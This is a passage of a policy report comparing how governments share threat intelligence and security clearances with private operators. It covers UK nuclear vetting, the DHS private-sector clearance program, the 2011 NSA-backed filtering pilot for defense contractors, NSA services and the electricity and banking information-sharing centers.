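| Counter Terrorist Check | Government vetting for links to terrorism | Access to places or material that terrorists might target |
| Security Check | Broader government vetting | Regular access to SECRET; occasional or supervised access to TOP SECRET |
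| Developed Vetting | The most intrusive vetting | Access to TOP SECRET |

The baseline is a pre-employment check that employers can usually approve themselves. According to the UK government's *Clearance and classification*, it applies to all government employees. The descriptions of what the upper two levels give access to come from recruitment firms, which are weaker sources: Morson's *Security clearance should be no barrier to nuclear career opportunities* for the Security Check and Scantec's *Understanding Security Clearance Requirements in the Nuclear and Defence Sectors* for Developed Vetting. ONR sets the minimum level for each type of site, material and information in an unpublished annex, so outsiders cannot match jobs to clearances precisely.

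The Security Check is the clearance level that matters most for the DBT. Morson reports that most roles with responsibility for designing or building nuclear assets require one. If so, many engineers who need the DBT already hold the right clearance for other reasons. They would still need a reason to read it, and clearance doesn't give access to all material. Even if they pass vetting, people without British citizenship carry the restriction "No Access to 'UK Eyes Only'".

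Companies can also join this system earlier than the American rules on facility clearances might suggest. ONR lets operators with an approved security plan sponsor their own staff for clearances, as well as companies that the government has approved to enter licensing or an early review of a reactor design. Its list of sponsors includes Rolls-Royce SMR, which is developing a small reactor. About a dozen of the 42 entries belong to EDF, the French state-owned company that runs Britain's working nuclear power stations. EDF can therefore sponsor clearances despite being owned by a foreign state, although the published list does not show what conditions the government may have attached.

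Vetting continues after staff receive their clearance. Employers carry out regular security appraisals and report failed drug tests, disciplinary action and other worrying behavior to ONR, which can suspend or withdraw a clearance. These checks are meant to guard against insider threats as much as to protect secrets.

### Learning about threats between revisions

Computer security threats can change a lot in three years, and ONR does not want operators to rely on the DBT alone. It expects them to collect and analyze their own threat intelligence, on a scale that suits the site. A plant with old analog controls and no network holding sensitive information has little to gain from a large intelligence team. ONR suggests sources such as the National Cyber Security Centre, the police, industry groups and commercial suppliers. The government also sets one of three response levels (normal, heightened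 or exceptional) for the whole industry, and sites tighten their security as the level rises.

The guide acknowledges that this has limits. If a site matters enough to a state, the state may attack it with methods nobody has seen before, and a defense built on records of past attacks will then fail. ONR responds with a forward-looking assessment of what attackers intend and can do. At ONR's request, Dragos, an American industrial cybersecurity company, supported this work with a public report on threats to the British nuclear sector over the following three years. Such a report can be shared with anyone because it doesn't depend on secret government sources, but for the same reason it can't replace intelligence from those sources.

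### The division of labor that the IAEA recommends

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries set standards for nuclear security, published its current guidance on the subject as *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021). Its reference number is NSS 10-G (Rev. 1). It gives separate roles to the state, to the "competent authorities" such as regulators, and to operators:

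- The state is responsible for the system as a whole and bases its security requirements on a national assessment of the threat.
- The competent authorities keep the assessment and the DBT under review and revise them when the threat changes.
- Operators design and test their defenses against the DBT. They also write contingency plans, which, under related IAEA recommendations that ONR cites, the authority should approve.

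Under the IAEA's procedure for writing a DBT, officials first screen the national assessment for relevant threats, then compile the attackers' characteristics, adjust them for "policy factors", and tailor the result to particular facilities. Governments may therefore adjust a DBT for reasons other than the evidence, as the NRC does, but only as a separate step after officials have described the attacker. GAO's complaint about the NRC's 2003 revision was largely that the agency had let policy adjustments overlap with the description of the attacker.

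Both countries fit the IAEA's outline, but they assign the second role differently. The NRC both writes and enforces the DBT, whereas in Britain a ministry writes it and ONR enforces it. ONR has some independence from both government and industry, but this is fairly recent. According to ONR's guidance on the regulations, *Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003* (2022), in the late 1990s the security regulator was effectively part of an organization it regulated. The government created an independent office in October 2001. The DBT itself could still come under pressure, because the ministry that issued it in 2022 was also responsible for business and energy policy.

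### How the two routes compare

Operators in both countries hold a protected threat document. The British one is classified, so its readers are formally closer to the intelligence, but they do not necessarily learn more. Much like their American counterparts, British managers read a conclusion drawn from many assessments, and nothing in the public guidance gives operators a right to see the underlying reports.

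Neither country publishes how many people read its document. More of a plant's staff can read the American document because it does not require a clearance. But Britain already clears many nuclear engineers, so adding a reader there may take little more than deciding that the person needs the document. The American method would be quicker to set up at a company with few cleared staff.

If an attacker proves stronger than the DBT assumes, responsibility is clearer in Britain than in the United States, at least on paper. The British government is primarily responsible for defeating that attacker. The operator is responsible for carrying out its approved plan and can face criminal charges if it fails to. In October 2024 a court convicted Sellafield Ltd, which runs a large nuclear site in northwest England, of three offenses over weak cybersecurity. According to the *National Law Review*, the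 charges included failing to follow its own cybersecurity plan between 2019 and 2023. The boundary is vaguer in the United States, where GAO found no agreed definition of an enemy-state attack.

It is hard to hold anyone accountable for the British promise. If ministers set the assumed threat too low, every site could comply and still have barriers too weak to hold attackers until help arrived. There appears to be no public audit of the British design basis threat as detailed as GAO's, so the people best placed to notice a weak assumption have agreed to keep it secret.

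## Clearances for company staff in transport and other sectors

American railroads, bus companies and pipelines have no public equivalent of the nuclear design basis threat. Someone at the company usually needs a security clearance to receive classified information about attackers. Since 2006, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has run a program to clear staff who cannot get a clearance in the ordinary way because their employers have no classified contract. However, according to DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Private Sector Clearance Program* (2018), "the vast majority" of the information that the department shares with companies is unclassified.

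### From nomination to clearance

A company employee can ask for a clearance, but a federal employee must nominate them. DHS's *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submissions*, filed in 2023, describes the procedure at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that helps companies protect critical infrastructure. The nominator records the person's name, contact details and job, and explains in writing why they need a clearance and how far it should extend. The head of the nominator's division must approve the nomination. A security specialist asks for the person's Social Security number and date and place of birth only after that approval, so that the department does not collect sensitive data on people it will not sponsor.

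The candidate next fills in the government's standard questionnaire for national security positions, and investigators check the answers. DHS then decides whether to grant the clearance based on the results. DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Critical Infrastructure Private Sector Clearance Program* (2011) describes a procedure under which the department could grant an interim clearance after initial checks, such as an FBI fingerprint check, while the full investigation continued. A successful candidate signs a nondisclosure agreement and takes annual security training.

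The 2011 rules allowed three kinds of candidate: leaders of an industry's coordinating body, owners or senior managers with the authority to "effectuate change", and subject matter experts. DHS wanted the experts partly for its own benefit. CISA (2023) describes the program's members as unpaid specialists with industry knowledge that federal agencies lack, so a cleared pipeline engineer may learn from a report and also help analysts understand it.

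The program is fairly small and normally sponsors people for Secret clearances. In 2023 CISA expected about 550 nominations a year, 110 fewer than in its previous estimate, and the equivalent of one and a half employees ran the process. Nominators must submit the form again when someone who already holds a clearance changes companies or comes up for reinvestigation.

### Where a cleared person can read the material

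This kind of clearance belongs to the person and does not make the company's offices an approved place for classified information, so the holder generally has to travel to a government room to see it. Many of these rooms are in fusion centers, state or city offices where federal, state and local agencies share information about threats. About 87 fusion centers had rooms for Secret material in July 2026, according to the National Archives' *State, Local, Tribal, and Private Sector Policy Advisory Committee (SLTPS-PAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). DHS had certified most of them, the FBI about 17, and the Department of War five or six.

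Neither the usual clearance nor the usual room is enough for Top Secret reports. If the invented pipeline company Northern Gas had obtained a clearance for its security chief through this program, the chief could have read a Secret version of the technician's report but not the Top Secret original.

Even people with the right clearance can have trouble getting into a room where they can discuss classified information. Lee Watson works at the Forge Institute, which helps Arkansas and its infrastructure companies with cybersecurity. In the National Archives' *State, Local, Tribal, Public Sector Policy Advisory Committee (SLTPS-PAC) Transcript* (2024), Watson complained that access to classified rooms for conversations and video calls "varies greatly" outside the Washington area. Watson wanted cleared people to be able to use these rooms for conversations without a formal agreement between the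 organizations involved. The office that oversees the intelligence agencies promised to look into it, but the request was still open five months later. In July 2026, DHS was planning to ask other agencies how they handle visit requests, aiming to make the requests easier for companies.

### Three executive orders and a program for companies

The program's legal basis came later, in stages. Executive Order 13549, signed in 2010, set common rules for sharing classified information with state, local, tribal and private organizations and put DHS in charge. In 2013, Executive Order 13636 directed DHS to speed up clearances for staff of infrastructure operators, giving priority to infrastructure where a cyber incident could have catastrophic effects on a region or the country.

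In 2015 Congress wrote the arrangement into law. *Title 6, §662* of the U.S. Code requires DHS to make the application process for security clearances available to appropriate representatives of infrastructure operators and of the bodies through which they share information, but it does not guarantee anyone a clearance.

Executive Order 13691, issued in 2015, designated DHS's cyber operations center as a critical infrastructure protection program and made the department responsible for managing the classified cybersecurity information shared through it. DHS carries out the order through the Classified Critical Infrastructure Protection Program. ISOO, the federal office that oversees the handling of classified information, later recognized DHS as one of the agencies in charge of security at private companies that hold such information.

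The program gives a company its own status, separate from its employees' clearances. DHS keeps a record of this status, which the Code of Federal Regulations calls "critical infrastructure entity eligibility status". The regulations exempt participants from the ordinary company eligibility rule for contractors. Under the main provision, 32 CFR 117.22 (*DHS CCIPP*), DHS oversees security and takes on duties similar to those of a facility security officer, the employee who looks after classified material at an ordinary contractor. That could help a utility that has never handled classified material and has no employees who know the rules.

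The provision is only a few sentences long, however, so a company considering the program would have to learn most of the terms from DHS. It does not specify which companies qualify, how DHS treats foreign shareholders, or whether participants may keep documents on their own premises. It requires participants to cooperate with DHS and comply with the wider rules for contractors. Their employees still need individual clearances, and CISA uses the same nomination form for them.

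### What GAO found in surface transportation

The best evidence on how clearances work in practice comes from GAO's *Surface Transportation Threats* (2024), an audit covering railroads, public transit, long-distance buses and pipelines. The auditors visited or held video interviews in six areas, including Chicago, Houston and Los Angeles. They spoke to 15 owners and operators, 15 federal field intelligence officers, transport inspectors, fusion center staff and five industry associations. GAO warns that the answers do not represent the whole industry, but they show that many of the people who were supposed to explain the clearance process to companies misunderstood it themselves.

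| Question | What some people believed | What headquarters officials told GAO |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the application? | CISA | Mainly the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), though CISA can sponsor some staff |
| Is there a limit on numbers? | TSA and CISA each cap the clearances they grant | There is no cap, but agencies should clear only the minimum necessary |
| Who is eligible? | Only top executives | A leadership post is not required |

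In one city, the TSA inspector sent companies interested in clearances to the local TSA intelligence officer. That officer thought CISA was responsible and would have referred them to it, while CISA officials said they relied on TSA. The confusion was partly understandable, because operators of higher-risk systems must report cyber incidents to CISA and their staff may qualify for clearances through either agency. Railroads that carry military supplies have also obtained clearances through the Defense Department, and some pipeline companies have done so through the Department of Energy.

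GAO concluded that these misunderstandings may have kept some companies from applying, but it could not say how many. TSA started between 34 and 50 applications a year from fiscal year 2018 to 2023, except in 2022, when it started 124. Officials gave two reasons for the jump. After criminals disrupted Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, TSA ordered selected operators to name at least two cybersecurity coordinators who were eligible for a clearance, and many of those coordinators applied. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 then made companies more interested in intelligence on hostile states. Applications fell back to 41 in fiscal year 2023. Demand seems to depend heavily on recent events, although a clearance is most useful to someone who has it before a crisis starts.

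Clearance holders received little classified information. Nine of the 15 intelligence officers had never or only rarely shared any with surface transport companies over the six years. Five others did so between twice a year and once a month. One officer's only classified briefings since 2020 were to a few operators, about cyber threats connected to the war in Ukraine. The officers explained that specific threats to transport were uncommon and that they could usually pass on what mattered in unclassified form.

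Even so, 14 of the 15 officers and 11 of the 15 operators thought the clearances worthwhile. Several said, in effect, that the agency would have someone to call if an urgent secret warning arrived. That is a reasonable argument for clearing a few people at each company, but a weak one for relying on clearances to inform long-term design, because one briefing on one war cannot give an operator a general picture of what a capable attacker can do. The nuclear industry's threat statements give uncleared plant staff a much fuller picture.

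### Repairs to the process

GAO also reported that in August 2023 the DHS chief security officer told TSA and CISA to stop granting clearances to outsiders, because the Secretary had never given either agency the authority to do so. Both can still start applications and recommend a decision, but DHS headquarters now makes the final decision. Two months later, neither agency knew when headquarters would seek to restore their role.

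The misunderstandings were easier to correct. GAO closed both of its recommendations to TSA after the agency finalized its procedures in July 2025, trained its staff and gave companies a fact sheet on sponsors, limits and eligibility. CISA wrote a fact sheet in 2024 but emailed it only once, so GAO counted its recommendation to CISA as partly met. The recommendation to DHS's intelligence office remained open, and the office expected to finish its work by February 2026.

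The clearance process itself still has gaps. At a January meeting transcribed in the National Archives' *State, Local, Tribal, and Private Sector Policy Advisory Committee* (2026), Richard Dejausserand, the DHS official in charge, described a "significant disconnect" between agencies over clearances. The Energy Department was nominating people without a clear policy on who could nominate them, and the Treasury was asking DHS to pay for clearances without an agreement between the two departments. Dejausserand insisted that the system was not broken, but promised a thorough review of Executive Order 13549 and a standard process.

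By July the committee had put off work on the clearance process to a later phase because the process was so complex. DHS decided to recruit members and build a web page first. Nine of the committee's seats for state, local, tribal and private representatives were vacant, so the companies that use the process had little say in how the government would change it.

### How many people, and how long they wait

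DHS sponsored clearances for about 7,800 people outside the federal government in July 2024, according to the National Archives' *SLTPS-PAC Public Meeting Transcript on July 10, 2024* (2024). Ninety percent held Secret clearances and the rest Top Secret. That total combines company staff with police officers and other state, local and tribal officials, and DHS did not give a separate figure for companies. It also excludes people sponsored by the FBI, the Defense Department or the Energy Department. The public therefore does not know how many people at infrastructure companies hold clearances, and the government may not know either. When GAO asked how many worked in surface transportation, DHS and CISA could not separate them from the others in their records.

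Some people hold clearances they no longer use. In the same year, DHS checked the people who supported its intelligence office's work and found more than 750 who no longer needed their clearances. One state official complained of being unable to get a list of the people cleared through the state.

Waiting times are also hard to establish. DHS reported cutting a backlog of 215 cases in early 2024 to around 20 by July, but these were mainly nominations for its intelligence office's work with state and local partners. Two years later, DHS cited a police officer on a child exploitation task force in Texas whose clearance had been pending for eight months. For clearances more generally, *How Long Does It Take to Process a Security Clearance* (Kyzer, 2025) reported that the total for the Secret level had risen from 140 to 168, apparently in days. If company staff in the DHS program wait about as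 long, their clearances take five or six months, which is much too long to wait once a warning has arrived.

Even the general figures should be read with caution. For GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), auditors recalculated 305 statistics that seven agencies had reported for one quarter of fiscal year 2024, and found 63 percent of them inaccurate or incomplete. Eighty-six percent of the figures on waiting times were inaccurate, a third of them by at least 20 percent. Most of these errors came from a calculation method that broke the government's own guidance and affected 95 percent of clearances. As a result, much of the data reported from 2020 to 2024 made the process look faster than it was. Officials said they had corrected the method for data from fiscal year 2025 onward, so any later rise in reported times may partly reflect the correction. DHS was not among the seven agencies,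 but the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out about 95 percent of the government's background investigations, was.

### When the cleared person cannot explain

Even with a clearance, the security chief at Northern Gas could not explain to colleagues why one brand of remote-access equipment must be replaced before winter. The engineer in charge would know only that the equipment works and that replacing it would interrupt maintenance, and the finance director would know only how much the replacement would cost.

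The chief could hide the classified reason from the engineer by ordering a review of all remote access, but that would take longer and cost more. The engineer might also solve the wrong problem, such as by strengthening passwords when the foreign unit has a way around them. Giving more executives clearances would help with the budget but not with the engineer's choice of design. GAO's interviews do not show how often this happens, because they covered how often officials shared classified information and how useful people considered a clearance, not what companies were able to change afterward.

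One possible remedy is a one-day read-in, in which an agency gives selected staff access for a single briefing. The engineer could then hear about the equipment and ask questions that would not occur to the chief. DHS's use of interim clearances suggests that the government can vet some people quickly, and the White House order allows it to disclose classified information to uncleared people in an emergency. But the engineer would leave under the same duty of silence and would still have to persuade colleagues, suppliers and maintenance contractors. A replacement project also lasts for months, and the engineer would have to go back to the agency with any later questions. Read-ins therefore suit a single decision, such as disconnecting a machine, better than a long redesign.

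A tearline can reach everyone involved. The company officers GAO heard from mostly worked this way, and their companies were generally satisfied with what they received. The complaints GAO heard suggest improvements. One industry group wanted advice on countering each threat, another wanted more analysis of trends, and two wanted information sooner. Advice is especially useful because an engineer can carry out "allow remote access only through a separate, monitored connection" without knowing who prompted it. The difficulty remains when the useful detail is itself secret, as with the brand of equipment at Northern Gas.

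A regulator can also give a manager a reason for security spending that can be repeated without disclosing classified information. After TSA ordered operators to improve their cybersecurity following the Colonial Pipeline attack, a security chief could cite the order when asking for money, whether or not it was based on intelligence. Such an order settles the argument over the budget, but because it is written for a whole industry, it may miss the weakness that matters at one company.

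Companies can instead nominate technical staff. DHS has accepted subject matter experts since at least 2011, and TSA does not require applicants to hold a leadership post. The mistaken belief that only executives qualify has probably made this problem worse. A cleared engineer can recognize which detail in a report matters and turn it into a design without repeating the secret to everyone who works on it. But an engineer without authority may have a convincing reason for the change and no way to share it with the person who controls the budget. Clearing one person who understands the equipment and another who can approve the spending would address both problems. TSA requires at least two coordinators per operator, which leaves room for such a pair if the company does not choose two executives.

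## Defense contractors: classified attack signatures tested against what companies already knew

In 2011 the Pentagon tested a way to protect whole companies with classified intelligence that their staff did not need to read. Internet providers took attack signatures from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and used them to filter traffic for some of the largest defense contractors. An evaluation then compared the NSA's data with what those firms already knew and, according to press accounts, found that the classified data added little.

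### From the NSA to a contractor's inbox

The internet providers were AT&T, Verizon and CenturyLink, according to EPIC, a privacy group that sued for the program's records. EPIC counts 15 protected contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, counts 17, and the Pentagon said there were about 20.

At first the Pentagon sent classified indicators straight to the providers. DHS took over that link in January 2012. The Department of Homeland Security's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the National Cyber Security Division Joint Cybersecurity Services* (2012) describes how the process worked from then on:

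1. Government analysts collect indicators, such as the sender and subject line of an infected e-mail or the internet name of a malicious site. They test them for false alarms on a trial sensor.
2. They send the indicators over secure channels to the internet provider, which turns them into signatures, pieces of code that detect a match automatically.
3. The provider checks the contractor's traffic against the signatures. It quarantines infected e-mail and stops the contractor's computers from reaching malicious sites by name.
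4. When a signature matches, the provider notifies the contractor, within the limits of their contract and any security rules.
5. If the contractor agrees, the provider also tells DHS that a match occurred, and DHS may tell the Pentagon.

Contractors did not see the signatures because a signature reveals the indicator behind it, and classified indicators had to stay on approved systems. A firm that loaded them into its own mail filter would have put classified data on an unapproved network, where its administrators could read it. Because the internet providers ran the filter, the government had to trust three companies with the list instead of fifteen or twenty. ExecutiveGov reports that under DHS, only cleared people at the providers and the department would exchange the data.

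The separation may not have been complete. In *Sharing intelligence helps contractors strengthen cyber defenses*, an August 2011 Pentagon news article, Miles wrote that officials were sharing classified intelligence with contractors "or" their internet providers. A contractor could also guess part of a signature from the e-mail its provider held back.

Because the indicators were secret, contractors could not search their old logs for them, and the provider's filter checked only new traffic. The pilot also used only two defenses, the e-mail quarantine and the block on malicious sites. An intruder who logged in with a stolen password, or an employee who copied files for a foreign intelligence service, would have triggered neither.

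The arrangement also raised a legal question, because US law generally forbids intercepting electronic communications without a court order or the consent of one party. EPIC cites reports that some Justice Department officials worried about breaking privacy laws. The NSA said that it would not filter the contractors' traffic itself or receive the malicious code that the providers caught. Under the DHS version, participating companies had to make sure that their users had consented to monitoring.

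### Two cases out of 52

About halfway through the planned 90 days, Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn said the pilot had revealed "hundreds of signatures we wouldn't previously have seen". Lynn also credited it with stopping hundreds of attempted intrusions. Those figures do not show how many attempts the contractors' own defenses would have stopped anyway.

Carnegie Mellon University and the Pentagon evaluated whether the classified signatures added to what companies already knew, but the government did not release the evaluation at the time. The *Washington Post* reported its main result, and other outlets summarized the story. According to Nextgov's *DHS takes key role in DOD cybersecurity program* (2012), the pilot detected 52 incidents of malicious activity, only two of them through NSA data. ExecutiveGov attributes those two to NSA data rather than data the companies already had.

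If ExecutiveGov's wording is right, NSA signatures could have matched many of the 52 cases, as long as the companies' own data would have caught them too. The result would then be a measure of how much the secret data added, not its accuracy. Neither outlet reported what counted as an incident, how serious the two cases were, or how the evaluators established what a company already knew. Lynn's hundreds of intrusions and the evaluators' 52 incidents are probably counts of different things, since one incident can include many attempts.

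If the figures are taken at face value, the companies would have missed about 4 percent of the detected cases without NSA data. That percentage is only a rough guide, because two more such cases would have doubled it. It also excludes any attack that neither the NSA nor the companies noticed.

Still, these companies could plausibly have had many of the signatures already, since Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman had been targets for years and could collect traces from attacks on their own networks. The Pentagon already ran a voluntary program for exchanging threat information with contractors, so some of what the firms knew may also have come from the government in unclassified form. The evaluators thought the filter could do more for companies with weaker defenses. They also concluded that internet providers could be trusted with NSA data, which was one of the questions the pilot was meant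 to test.

The commander of US Cyber Command later acknowledged initial shortcomings in how the pilot had shared data. The commander said officials had applied the lessons and that industry does not always see attempted attacks against it, Defense Daily reported. Representative James Langevin, who co-founded a congressional group on cybersecurity, drew a broader conclusion from the result: "Signature-based defenses alone will never be enough".

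The evaluation is good evidence that classified indicators are not necessarily new to a well-defended company. Indicators come from the traces attacks leave, and victims can often find the same traces themselves. An assumption about attackers' capabilities also covers things that may never appear on the victim's network, such as how many attackers there are and how patient they are. The pilot gave contractors no description of those capabilities, so it could not show whether they already had a realistic one.

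To test that, an agency could ask security managers to write down the attacker they were preparing for, compare their answers with the classified assessment, and then see whether those who read the assessment redesigned anything. Nobody appears to have done this with the pilot companies. The figure of two in 52 therefore does not show whether a company, including an AI developer, needs classified intelligence to plan its defenses.

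### Opening the filter to other industries

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the Pentagon continued the program despite the mixed result. In January 2013, DHS replaced the documents for the joint pilot with a privacy assessment for a permanent program, Enhanced Cybersecurity Services. The next month, Executive Order 13636 required DHS to open the program to all 16 sectors that the government classes as critical infrastructure. The order also sped up clearances for infrastructure staff.

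The program expanded slowly. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Implementation Status of the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Program* (2014) found 40 participating organizations in May 2014. In March 2014, participants came from only three sectors: defense, energy and communications. Only two internet providers were delivering the service, and DHS had added none since taking over the program in February 2013.

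Secrecy rules caused part of the delay. DHS could share information classified up to Top Secret, including intelligence from specially protected sources, so a new provider needed cleared staff, approved rooms and an approved system. The checks could take eight months. Twenty-two organizations had signed agreements to receive the indicators, to protect either their customers or only their own networks, but most did not yet meet the security requirements. A company protecting only its own network had to meet the same requirements as an internet provider, and it would have seen the classified indicators itself, which the pilot was designed to avoid.

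Marketing was also a problem, because DHS did not deal directly with the companies it wanted to protect and relied mainly on the providers to sell the service. A provider would have to pay for secure facilities before it knew whether enough customers would sign up. Both working providers told the auditors that DHS could do more to publicize the program.

The inspector general also heard a complaint that resembles the pilot's result. DHS was sending the providers 50 to 60 indicators three times a week, and one provider said that some were redundant, that the format varied, and that most of the information was unclassified and available elsewhere. DHS analysts reviewed the indicators by hand and could not check whether one was unique to the program, so DHS could not have repeated the 2011 comparison. DHS accepted the auditors' recommendation to develop a system for managing and analyzing the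 indicators.

DHS later opened the service to all public and private organizations based in the United States, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site. DHS also added analysis of network flow records, which list the computers that communicated and when. These records can reveal suspicious behavior that e-mail filters and lists of malicious sites would miss.

### The Pentagon's exchange with contractors

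Contractors also exchange threat information directly with the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. In May 2012, the department opened its voluntary information-sharing program to all eligible contractors and made the classified filtering service one part of it (*DoD Announces Expansion of Defense Industrial Base Voluntary Cybersecurity Information Sharing Activities*, 2012).

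Analysts at the DoD Cyber Crime Center, which also does digital forensics, run the exchange. Its network includes more than 1,100 contractors and government partners, according to the center's *DC3 Mission*. The center also receives the reports that contractors must file under their contracts after certain cyber incidents. Its analysts add intelligence from other sources and share the findings, so that a break-in at one supplier can become a warning for others. They also examine malware and staff a 24-hour hotline.

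In this arrangement the government and contractors both share information, whereas the government learned little more from the 2011 filter than that a signature had matched. A contractor's report can include the intruder's files and route through the network. It also gives analysts a reason to talk to that company, and they can explain an attacker's methods more fully in conversation than in a list of addresses.

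The DoD Cyber Crime Center's *DC3 Annual Report 2025*, published in April 2026, counts 1,296 threat reporting products and 170,503 usable indicators for 2025. The center also held 26 meetings and outreach sessions with individual contractors and began building a platform to share indicators automatically.

These numbers measure the center's output, not how many indicators were new to the companies or how many attacks they stopped. At the match rate Tostes and colleagues found, a contractor that loaded the center's entire 2025 output would get about 70 matches. Indicators chosen for defense firms should match more often, but the published totals are not enough to confirm this. The 26 sessions could have reached only a small share of the network's more than 1,100 partners.

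### Free services from the NSA

The NSA now also works with contractors directly. It set up its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center in December 2020, according to AFCEA, a military communications association. The NSA reported that the center grew from fewer than ten partners to more than 100 in its first year. By the end of fiscal year 2024, the center had more than 1,300 partners, including large contractors and the technology firms that serve them.

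The center aims its free services largely at smaller suppliers. Under NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services*, a company qualifies if it has an active defense contract, even as a subcontractor, or has access to nonpublic department information. The eligibility rules do not mention a security clearance, and enrollment can take less than 30 minutes. The company does not have to report incidents to the center, although its contracts may require it to report them elsewhere.

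| Service | How it works | What the company gets |
|---|---|---|
| Protective DNS | A filter checks each site name against threat lists that include NSA data before a computer can connect | Blocked connections to known malicious sites |
| Attack surface management | Specialists look for weaknesses in systems that anyone can reach from the internet | A ranked list of things to fix |
| Threat intelligence collaboration | NSA analysts share nonpublic information over a secure channel | Indicators, warnings and a chance to ask questions |
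| Autonomous penetration testing | An AI-driven tool attacks the company's internal network at its request | A list of weaknesses, and proof that a repair worked |

Protective DNS closely resembles the 2011 block on malicious sites. Commercial firms help run the service, and some of its indicators come from the NSA's interception of foreign communications. The intelligence exchange goes further than the pilot did, because a contractor's analysts can ask the NSA what a finding means. The two services that look for weaknesses reveal little about any attacker, since an intelligence agency can report a weakness without saying who has tried to exploit it.

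The center also covers AI security, through a group that publishes advice for defense companies and for operators of sensitive government systems.

The center's published results look much stronger than the pilot's. The NSA says the program blocked more than 3.4 million threats in fiscal 2024 among just over 20 suppliers to the US military command in Europe. About 3.2 million of those blocks, or 94 percent, came directly from indicators the agency supplied.

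That figure is consistent with the two cases in 52 because the NSA counted which list produced a block, while the Carnegie Mellon evaluators looked at what the companies would have missed without the NSA. A single infected computer can try to reach the same malicious site thousands of times, and each attempt may count as a threat. A commercial filter might also have stopped many of the same connections. But small suppliers know less about attackers than Lockheed Martin does, so the NSA's data probably adds more for them, as the evaluators had expected. A fair test would run a good commercial filter beside the NSA's and count what only the NSA's caught.

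Some of the center's individual cases are better evidence of practical value, although the NSA chose which ones to publish. Tips from several companies helped it discover attackers scanning contractors' networks for a known weakness, and it warned contractors before it could detect any break-in. It also found vulnerable software at several of the shipping and air transport companies that serve the military. The companies installed fixes within hours of the warning and confirmed that nobody had broken in. These warnings helped because they arrived early and told each company what to repair.

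The NSA's free services still reach only a small share of defense contractors. By the end of fiscal 2024, 1,000 companies had enrolled, out of a defense industrial base that the agency puts at more than 100,000. The agency partly makes up for this by reporting flaws to software makers, whose fixes protect all their customers. Its current description of the services mentions "hundreds" of customers for the intelligence exchange but gives no newer count of attacks stopped.

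### What contractors still ask for

*AI and Cybersecurity in the Defense Industrial Base* (2026), a lobbying document from the Internet Security Alliance, sets out what one part of the industry wants from the US government. The alliance, an industry association, based it on a presentation by JR Williamson, security chief of the contractor Leidos, and a discussion among its board members. The document reflects the concerns of large companies more directly than those of small suppliers.

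The alliance asks for a clearinghouse where companies and agencies share information about threats to AI systems and the tools they connect to. It wants the clearinghouse to give companies information they can act on, not just collect reports. The alliance says a Treasury project called "Gold Eagle" is beginning to fill this role. It also wants companies that disclose attacks to be protected from further harm for reporting them.

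Money is a larger concern for small suppliers. The best AI models can combine several minor software flaws into a serious attack, so the alliance wants companies to test their systems continuously with AI instead of scanning them occasionally. Many suppliers cannot afford that, but state-backed attackers can use the same models against them. The board discussed subsidized or shared tools for smaller cleared contractors, since large contractors cannot take over security for thousands of suppliers. The NSA's free penetration testing meets part of this need for companies that enroll.

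The alliance also wants the government to measure whether its programs improve security, including how much companies benefit from shared threat information. Its board questioned whether the Pentagon's existing cybersecurity certification for contractors has produced better results. The sharing programs raise the same question because they mostly publish counts of members, indicators and blocked connections, which don't show whether companies are more secure.

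The paper does not propose more clearances or an official description of the attacker that contractors should plan for. Large contractors like Leidos already have cleared staff and long experience with state attacks, so they may feel little need for either. A small supplier with no cleared employees might see more need for them.

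## Electricity and banking: sector information-sharing centers

Electric utilities and banks rely more on each other for threat information than defense contractors do, who get much of theirs from the government that buys their products. Utilities and banks share this information through information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs). An ISAC collects reports of attacks and suspicious events from companies in one sector, adds its own analysis, and sends the result to the other members, usually without naming the company that reported. Government agencies also contribute, but most of the information is unclassified, so members can read it without a clearance.

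### Who runs the centers and who pays

Sector information-sharing centers originated with Presidential Decision Directive 63, which President Clinton signed in May 1998. It directed officials to encourage companies to create a center for gathering and analyzing reports of attacks, and left the design to the companies. It suggested borrowing from the Centers for Disease Control, which tracks disease outbreaks. The directive described a single center, but industries built their own. The banking and electricity industries each had one by the end of 1999, and the US government has since proposed one for AI companies.

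The electricity center, the E-ISAC, is a division of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit that writes and enforces standards for the high-voltage grid. Ball (2025), the center's chief executive, described its work to Congress in *Testimony of Michael Ball*. The center has more than 1,900 member and partner organizations, and its members account for over 85 percent of the electricity meters in North America. Equipment makers and security firms can join through a separate program, which had 22 members.

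Electricity customers ultimately pay for the E-ISAC, because NERC charges the industry fees that utilities pass on in their bills. APPA, LPPC and TAPS (2026), three associations representing public power utilities, calculate that those fees will rise from $78 million in 2022 to $153 million in 2029. The fees fund all of NERC's work, including the E-ISAC. The banks' center, FS-ISAC, charges its members dues based on their size.

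NERC also enforces security rules, so a utility that reports a break-in may also be admitting that it broke one. The center therefore keeps its staff apart from NERC's enforcement staff. According to E-ISAC's *Information Sharing Guide* (2026), the center does no compliance reviews and names the source of a report only with that organization's consent. Members can post to its online portal with or without their names, but they must still file any incident reports that the law or NERC's standards require.

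A critic quoted in E&E News' *Grid's 'town crier' separates cyber signal from noise* called the center "notoriously inefficient" and thought it could do much more if it were fully separated from NERC. But one advantage of the connection is that NERC can issue security alerts to the whole industry and, at the higher alert levels, require companies to report on their progress in fixing the problem, while an independent group of utilities could only request those reports.

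### How members limit onward sharing

Members control where their information goes with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that the sender puts on a message. Security teams in many countries use the same labels:

| Label | Who may see the message |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who received it |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organization who need it |
| Amber | Those people, and clients of the organization who need it |
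| Green | The wider security community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

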